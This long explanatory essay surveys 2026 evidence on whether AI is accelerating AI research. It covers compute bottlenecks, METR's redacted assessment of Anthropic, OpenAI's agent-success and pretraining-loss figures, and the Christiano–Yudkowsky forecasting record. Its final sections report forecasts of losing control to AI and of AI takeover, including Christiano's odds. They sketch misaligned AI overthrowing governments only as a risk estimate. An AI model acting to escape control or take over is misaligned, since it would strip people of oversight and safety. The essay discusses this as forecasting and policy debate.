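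How well small experiments work depends on what researchers want to learn. Small models let OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss once it had chosen the training method, but Kaplan's small models misled companies about which method to choose. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but a constant advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, and nobody knows how far they could go.

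Doubling software efficiency also lets a company train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so it can run more experiments with them. But the company's best model improves too. If each useful experiment needs 1% of the compute used to train that model, and the company has enough research compute for 100 experiments, it can still run only 100 after efficiency doubles. Better software therefore allows more useful experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from models that are further and further behind the best one.

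Forethought replies that such a bottleneck should already have slowed progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is weaker evidence against the bottleneck if much of that progress came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, because it could then have continued even while a shortage of large experiments was holding researchers back.

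Forethought argues more convincingly that economists' estimates of σ don't cover anything like an intelligence explosion. The estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, not a million. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median estimate was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Companies may also reorganise their research once labour is abundant, and economists' long-run estimates of σ are often closer to 1 because of this kind of adjustment.

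A thought experiment makes low caps harder to believe. If OpenAI had the same chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as its present median employee, it would surely make much slower progress. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefit of better and faster researchers ran out just above the present human level. A defender of low caps can answer that companies have deliberately bought enough chips to keep their present staff busy, and that far better staff would soon need more. This answer is reasonable if a company adds more researchers, but less so if it adds brilliant ones who need fewer experiments.

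Forethought still takes the objection seriously. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If compute does become a serious constraint, Forethought expects this to happen mainly in the later stages.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Economic theory can't supply the missing number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves bottlenecks in experiments and training to future research. Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers had also nearly exhausted the statistics from past AI progress and should run experiments on the research process itself.

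They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its software. Another proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. They also want experiments that separate improvements in data from other software progress, because an explosion might be less likely if most gains have come from better data. However, testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

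Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of assigning human researchers at random, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Answers about doubling would have to be very precise. In the equal-weight formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1. A manager could hardly tell these apart, yet the first implies that adding labour can at most double the speed of progress, while the second implies no cap. Much larger changes in labour would be more informative, and AI agents make them affordable.

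Outsiders can also watch for indirect evidence. In January 2026 a LessWrong post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, listed observations that would make its author think experiments need little compute. It would be strong evidence if academics with few chips, or Chinese companies short of chips because of export restrictions, kept making large contributions to AI methods. It would also be strong evidence if optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, were developed on small projects and kept working on large ones. The author also wanted to see whether progress kept accelerating once chip production neared its limits, which would suggest that labour was responsible. These observations may be hard to interpret if, for instance, a leading company made the same discovery earlier and kept it secret. The author expected some evidence within a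 year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030.

A commenter doubted that human research could be informative at all. An explosion might depend on some ability that humans can barely increase but AI can, such as inventing theories fast enough to make a thousand years of conceptual progress without experiments. Studying human research would then be as uninformative as studying the years before COVID-19 to learn how fast the virus spreads. The author replied that early automated researchers would probably resemble a large human workforce, especially if people still managed them. If so, evidence from human research is useful for the start of a takeoff but much less useful for its later stages. The commenter added that if one generation of AI failed to start an explosion, the next might still do it.

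METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, noted that growth in the company's training compute had not sped up. This is rough evidence against the most pessimistic view of compute, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But Davidson thought it didn't test the more moderate possibility that compute caps progress at several times today's pace. It also couldn't show what would happen to methods that depend on scale if training compute stopped growing.

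## Acceleration measured inside AI companies in 2026

Until 2026, estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research came from economic models, small surveys and the history of human research. Then Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing figures about their own work, and Anthropic let outsiders study some of its private records. Both companies' figures show signs of faster progress, but it is harder to tell how much of it AI caused.

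### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the evaluators worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators didn't try the unreleased models, so they relied on the company's records and on what its researchers told them.

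The main public measurement of acceleration inside AI companies was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so the index could include models it had never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because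 Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

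Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Even full access might not resolve the question, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

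Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible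 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Forethought had warned that outsiders might notice an acceleration late, and the public learned of this one several months after it began.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

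She measured progress by effective compute. Training compute was not growing any faster, so software had to supply all the extra progress. If software used to supply a share *s* of progress, then doubling the total requires software to improve

(1 + *s*) ÷ *s*

times as fast. That is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra's estimate was 2.5 to 3, and she widened it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. This step assumes that the index rises by the same amount whenever effective compute doubles.

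To allow for the chips that experiments need, Cotra assumed that labour and experimental compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. The pace of software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. If compute instead has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the pace grows with the cube root of labour, and the same speedup requires 8 to 27 times as much.

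Cotra then allowed for ideas getting harder to find, so researchers need increasing help from AI just to maintain the new pace. Suppose that each year of software progress at the old rate requires 50% more research effort than the last, and that ordinary growth in staff and chips used to provide the increase. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, the company makes 15 months of old-rate progress in six months, but ordinary growth covers only six of those 15 months. AI has to provide the extra effort for the other nine, which is about 36%. Under Cotra's assumptions, that requires about 84% more labour, so a speed-up of 6.25 times at the start has to reach about 11.5 times by the end of the six months.

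Cotra's own guess was that researchers were currently getting as much done as if they thought, read, typed and did everything else about ten times faster, though she thought a substantially higher or lower number was plausible. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less than such a speedup.

This calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't confirm that it did. The results are also sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and software used to supply half of it, the same steps give factors of 1.8 for software and 3.2 for labour, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

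### Counting code and asking staff

A different estimate starts with the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. The company said that each contributor added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research this represented. He said the conclusion was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

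Coding is only part of research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, eight times as much code raises their total output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. His central estimate was about 2.5, and he thought that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output.

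The main objection is that a line of code may be worth less than before. AI often writes longer programs for the same job, and people now ask for code they wouldn't have written by hand. If the new code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and output rises by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also worthless, output rises by a factor of only about 1.5.

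Kwa's estimate is lower than Cotra's partly because it covers an earlier period and counts only AI's help with coding. But the gap is still large. If AI had sped up only the coding half of research, a tenfold increase in output would require a hundred times as much code. So Cotra's figure is plausible only if AI also saves researchers a lot of time on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

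Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra noted was close to her estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were using older models, and some had little experience with AI tools.

METR later struggled to repeat the experiment because many developers refused to do any of their work without AI. Those developers may be the ones who benefit most, so their absence probably lowers the measured speed-up. METR (2026) thought AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

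Surveys can also be wrong in the other direction. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR has had similar trouble with its own surveys, and acknowledged in May that people find it difficult to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

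### How much research OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in the autumn. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

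The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

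These rates don't measure the share of all research that AI does, since staff choose which tasks to hand over. But if agents did 46% of all the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to save researchers at least 90% of the time their work used to take. Some of that saving could come from tasks that agents only partly complete, which OpenAI's figure doesn't count.

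*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argued that the November figures cast doubt on METR's conclusion about Anthropic. OpenAI's models were nearly as good as Anthropic's, and its researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July. Lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, Grendel1209 expected a similar effect at OpenAI.

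The flat number of experiments is a reason not to treat tokens or code as research progress. Much of the extra code may have been of little use, or OpenAI's researchers may have been short of chips, as Erdil and Barnett would predict. The researchers may also have been learning more from each experiment, in which case progress could speed up without more experiments. Four days later, OpenAI published other figures that suggested faster progress.

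### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

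Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite. In the formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If the reducible loss starts at 0.50 and each year's growth in compute removes 10% of what remains, loss falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and about 0.041 in the third. To keep loss falling by the same amount each year, a company therefore has to increase effective compute faster and faster.

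A sevenfold increase in slope is very hard to explain with this formula alone. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to start growing ten-millionfold a year to produce that increase. It is more probable that the earlier slope was unusually flat or that new methods changed the scaling law itself.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The large fall in loss began with GPT-5.3.

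gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explained the fall without giving AI any special role. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated and then quickly trained larger models on chips it already had. gw thought that anyone who credited AI should first have to rule this out.

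The numbers fit this account reasonably well. On Cotra and Denain's lines, loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three years or so before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. This averages a little under 0.05 a year over the whole period, so a long delay followed by a period of catching up could have produced the same graph. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but it could keep falling quickly if AI is now finding the improvements.

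The graph may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that its shape came from the way OpenAI had measured loss, and OpenAI admitted that its sample of code was small. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation but noted that OpenAI had changed, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how its models divide text into tokens, which could also distort the graph. That change came well before 2026, so it could affect the earlier slope but not the sharp fall since February.

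Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection when he published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

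Broad capability indices did not show the same change of slope in 2026 as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Yudkowsky saw the problem he had raised in 2021 in OpenAI's graph, that nobody can infer a model's abilities from its loss. "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where", he wrote.

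### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had warned in 2022 that AI might run out of text, also doubted that AI was behind Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) compared Anthropic with OpenAI on the ordinary Epoch index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asked why each company had sped up only once if the second change came from AI doing research, and suggested that perhaps Anthropic had started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

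This would help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer, because OpenAI was already moving at its faster pace for much of METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. It would also mean the acceleration might fade as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive. However, METR saw Anthropic's private data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training, so it should have been able to notice a late expansion. METR thought causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025, but it still attributed the October 2026 pace mostly to AI. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell how well METR ruled out nostalgebraist's explanation.

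Anthropic's larger Mythos models might account for another part of the speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph as a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models ruled this out. dprkay accepted that there had been more than a jump. If the Mythos jump was a one-off gain from a larger model, the lasting acceleration is still smaller than METR's central estimate.

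### Which parts of the feedback loop the data test

Faster progress brings the full automation of AI research closer, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating afterwards with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson separated these questions by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

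He thought the evidence was strongest for the link from better AI to more labour. AECI scores had risen by only about two years' worth of earlier progress, and he would have expected that to add much less research labour than METR's findings implied. This inference depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Davidson found slightly more support than before for the link from research effort to better AI. METR thought that causes other than AI had helped in late 2025, which suggested to him that each increase in effort was producing more progress than he had assumed. If AI contributed little labour but progress still doubled in speed, improvements must have become easier to find, unless hiring or experimental compute had also sped up. Anyone who shares nostalgebraist's doubts about the contribution of AI labour therefore has some reason to think that research pays off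 better than expected. But if the gain came from starting reinforcement learning late, it may not happen again.

The data barely test whether labour can keep adding to total effort when chips are scarce. In the equal-weight formula, making software progress three times as fast requires about 9 times the labour if σ is 1 and about 12 times if σ is 0.83. Cotra's estimate of 10 is far too rough to distinguish between these values. Making progress twenty times as fast requires 400 times the labour if σ is 1 and about 100,000 times if σ is 0.83.

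METR reported no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which Davidson counted as slight evidence against chips being a limit. But METR wasn't confident in its finding, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concluded that the evidence made an intelligence explosion more likely but that "it could still go either way".

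## How the forecasts came out and how the disputants revised them

Most of Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement in 2021 was about events that haven't happened yet. A few of their forecasts now have results, and these don't clearly favour either man. Christiano's views have changed much more than the results alone would require. By November 2026, he put a higher probability on overwhelmingly powerful AI arriving within one year than he had once put on it arriving within ten.

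### The olympiad bet

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best school pupils have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano wrote out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could earn a gold medal under time limits similar to those for human contestants. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

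Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an AI that had scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. Both systems solved five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. That result was consistent with Christiano's separate forecast, which gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

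Yudkowsky had considered a gold medal about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's forecasting by about two to one. Christiano had agreed in advance to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a win, which is the same factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84).

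The result is weaker evidence about takeoff, because the bet was about when an ability would arrive, not whether it would arrive in a jump. DeepMind's systems had already come within a point of gold in 2024, although they took up to three days on some problems. Still, Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because he thought it would suggest that progress depended more on how much effort people put into a problem than on scaling models smoothly.

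AI also solved a famous mathematical problem before it did much for economic growth. Yudkowsky had thought in 2021 that this order of events would fit his view better. In September 2026, a system of 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel compares the 130 billion tokens the agents wrote to about 4,000 years of one person's working thought (*Noam Brown*, 2026). The result is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since Christiano had said that such a result wouldn't surprise him much.

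### Revenue and world output

Christiano's guess about the programming assistant Codex was probably too low. Revenue that starts below $10 million a year and doubles annually is still below $320 million after five years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's rival product, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by April 2026. Claude Code's revenue can't settle a forecast about Codex, but the market grew much faster than Christiano's guess implied. Yudkowsky's forecast was so wide that this growth does little to support his view.

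Revenue also provides some evidence for Christiano. In a 2023 calculation for Byrnes, he supposed that an abrupt takeoff would start during one of six successive tenfold increases in AI revenue from $10 million a year, each equally likely. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, which is 3.3 of the six increases. On that supposition, the chance of getting this far without an abrupt takeoff was about 45%, whereas Christiano's own view made it nearly certain. This moves the odds towards him by a factor of about 2.2, roughly as much as the olympiad result moved them towards Yudkowsky. Byrnes never accepted the supposition, though, so the calculation only counts against someone who does.

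Christiano's best-known forecast, the output test, has no result yet. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and it expected about the same for 2026.

The longer growth stays around 3% a year, the harder it becomes for a takeoff that starts soon to count as slow. Suppose world output first doubles in one year in 2029. For the takeoff to be slow by Christiano's definition, output must already have doubled over a four-year period, and the latest such period runs from the end of 2024 to the end of 2028. If growth is 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to be about 37% in both 2027 and 2028.

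Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, reported in 2026 that Christiano had just told him the chance of slow takeoff was 40%. In late 2021 Christiano had put it at about two in three. He now expects his own test to fail, but this doesn't mean he expects an abrupt jump, since AI could improve in small steps too quickly for businesses to keep up.

Thomas Larsen, another contributor to AI 2027, lists “fast” and “slow” takeoff among the concepts he wishes people relied on less. In *thomas larsen's shortform*, he calls them very unclear and mentions Christiano's test as one of several ways to define them. The test is important because it measures whether people will see an economic transformation before the most dangerous systems exist. But it combines the speed of AI progress with the speed of adoption, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about both.

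### Who predicted the last four years better

The LessWrong writer who reread *AGI Ruin* in 2026 credited Christiano's 2022 reply with several forecasts that are too loose to score with a formula. Christiano had expected companies to train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and AI to speed up fields such as software engineering before it could do anything overwhelming. The writer thought Christiano had even anticipated the idea of time horizons when GPT-3 was the best model available to the public. Christiano had also expected the first major contributions to science to come from people working closely with AI that used tools, rather than from a model trained only on text that designed something like nanotechnology in one go.

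The writer originally said that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the path of AI "pretty precisely". Kokotajlo objected that this was basically true only of Christiano. He agreed that Christiano was ahead of Yudkowsky but said the gap wasn't huge, pointing to the olympiad bet and to Christiano's lower probability of a slow takeoff.

Rohin Shah replied that he and others had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time. When someone asked Shah around 2018 or 2019 why he found a fast takeoff implausible, he said the completely implausible part was an AI improving itself within days or months before anyone had seen anything remotely comparable. People now say that MIRI never predicted this, and that its views only didn't rule it out. Shah wasn't sure whether that was true, but he said he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to his understanding of MIRI's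 writing. Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that it was just Christiano but still thought that nobody had met the standard of "pretty precisely", and the writer softened the sentence.

Another commenter partly supported MIRI's defenders, noting that Yudkowsky had been openly undecided about takeoff speed in his 2008 paper on AI risk and had stressed preparing for the fastest plausible case. That is a reasonable way to plan, but his view allowed for nearly every speed, so it is hard to give him much credit for it as a forecaster.

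In his defence, Yudkowsky says that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its trajectory, and that nobody should expect him to forecast AI in the near term. The writer answered that some people who disagree with Yudkowsky did predict much of AI's trajectory and had cited those predictions while arguing with him, so perhaps they understand something about AI that he doesn't.

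The rocket comparison assumes that the outcome of AI development doesn't depend on the path it takes, which is one of the points in dispute. Weaker AI could change the outcome if it helps researchers with alignment or frightens governments into acting. Yudkowsky may still be right about the outcome, but four years of step-by-step improvement in AI are little evidence either way.

In 2021 Yudkowsky had claimed credit for his earlier views, saying that the history of AI had fit them better than Hanson's. Christiano replied that he didn't trust track records imagined in hindsight, and that anyone who wanted credit should have made predictions beforehand. He expected to do better than Yudkowsky on their bets and promised to change his views if he didn't. They agreed on so few bets that the results are hardly a fair test of either man's views.

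### Christiano's probabilities in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, with a seat on its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk of irreversibly losing control of AI within a year and a 15% risk within three. He was very unsure when AI research would be fully automated and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He thought six months of fully automated research might bring more progress in algorithms than the nine years since the transformer.

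Two months later he was more worried. He spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, and *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". Then, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that could overthrow a government, would exist within a year if development didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed.

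Christiano also gave estimates for other questions in his lectures. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him saying that building AI as quickly as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. He also gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, which is higher than his 10% partly because it includes collateral damage.

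Christiano gave the interview as a private citizen, and he had described his September numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. His position at OpenAI may give him information that outsiders lack and can't examine. The position also gives him a stake in a company whose products he describes as extremely powerful. Wilkins complains instead that such warnings are hard to reconcile with a seat on the board of a company building the technology.

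Christiano has mainly revised his timing since 2021, when he gave comparable AI a 5 to 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from its timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016. Christiano has also become more open to a very fast takeoff, which he previously thought unlikely.

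### The grades and revisions of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project made its forecasts easier to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027 with what had happened in 2025. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July, they raised this to about 75% as more data came in. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model reached 74.5%. Its prediction that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year was slightly too low. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that AI had sped up research less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario.

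At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 placed in 2027 would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the forecasters soon began moving their dates earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he reduced the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasters' dates only slightly earlier.

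The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

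Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for replacing researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team could not confidently explain the model's error. That is a reason to trust the February date less than the simpler estimates, because it comes from a small and unusual subset of runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. METR's figure could also be too high, in which case the original model was more accurate than it now looks.

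Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. He also thought many of them were just catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

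### Whether the camps have converged

In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion. It announced a new panel on the same question for October 2026, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. The disagreement is now mainly about whether the explosion comes within a few years.

On Patel's podcast in late November, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough that the world needed a serious plan.

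Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027. Erdil said he differed from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believed in an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo expects automated research to quickly remove AI's current weaknesses, including its need for enormous amounts of data.

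Christiano and Kokotajlo have moved closer together on dates, partly for the same reason. METR's report was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another response to it. If METR overestimated how much AI was helping Anthropic, both forecasts could be wrong. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for those dates than if they had relied on separate evidence.

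Christiano and Yudkowsky have also come closer on what should happen next. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano saying of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". Christiano wants them to pause this work until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Yudkowsky and Soares went further in their 2025 book, calling for an international ban on building superintelligence. The writer who reread *AGI Ruin* saw this as a retreat from Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that restraint by the leading powers would only buy time. A commenter disagreed because Yudkowsky had made an exception for a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere on Earth.

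They still disagree about alignment. In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated the subject with Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at several AI companies. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky rejected that kind of hope in *AGI Ruin*, and an earlier date for superintelligence gives him no reason to change his mind.
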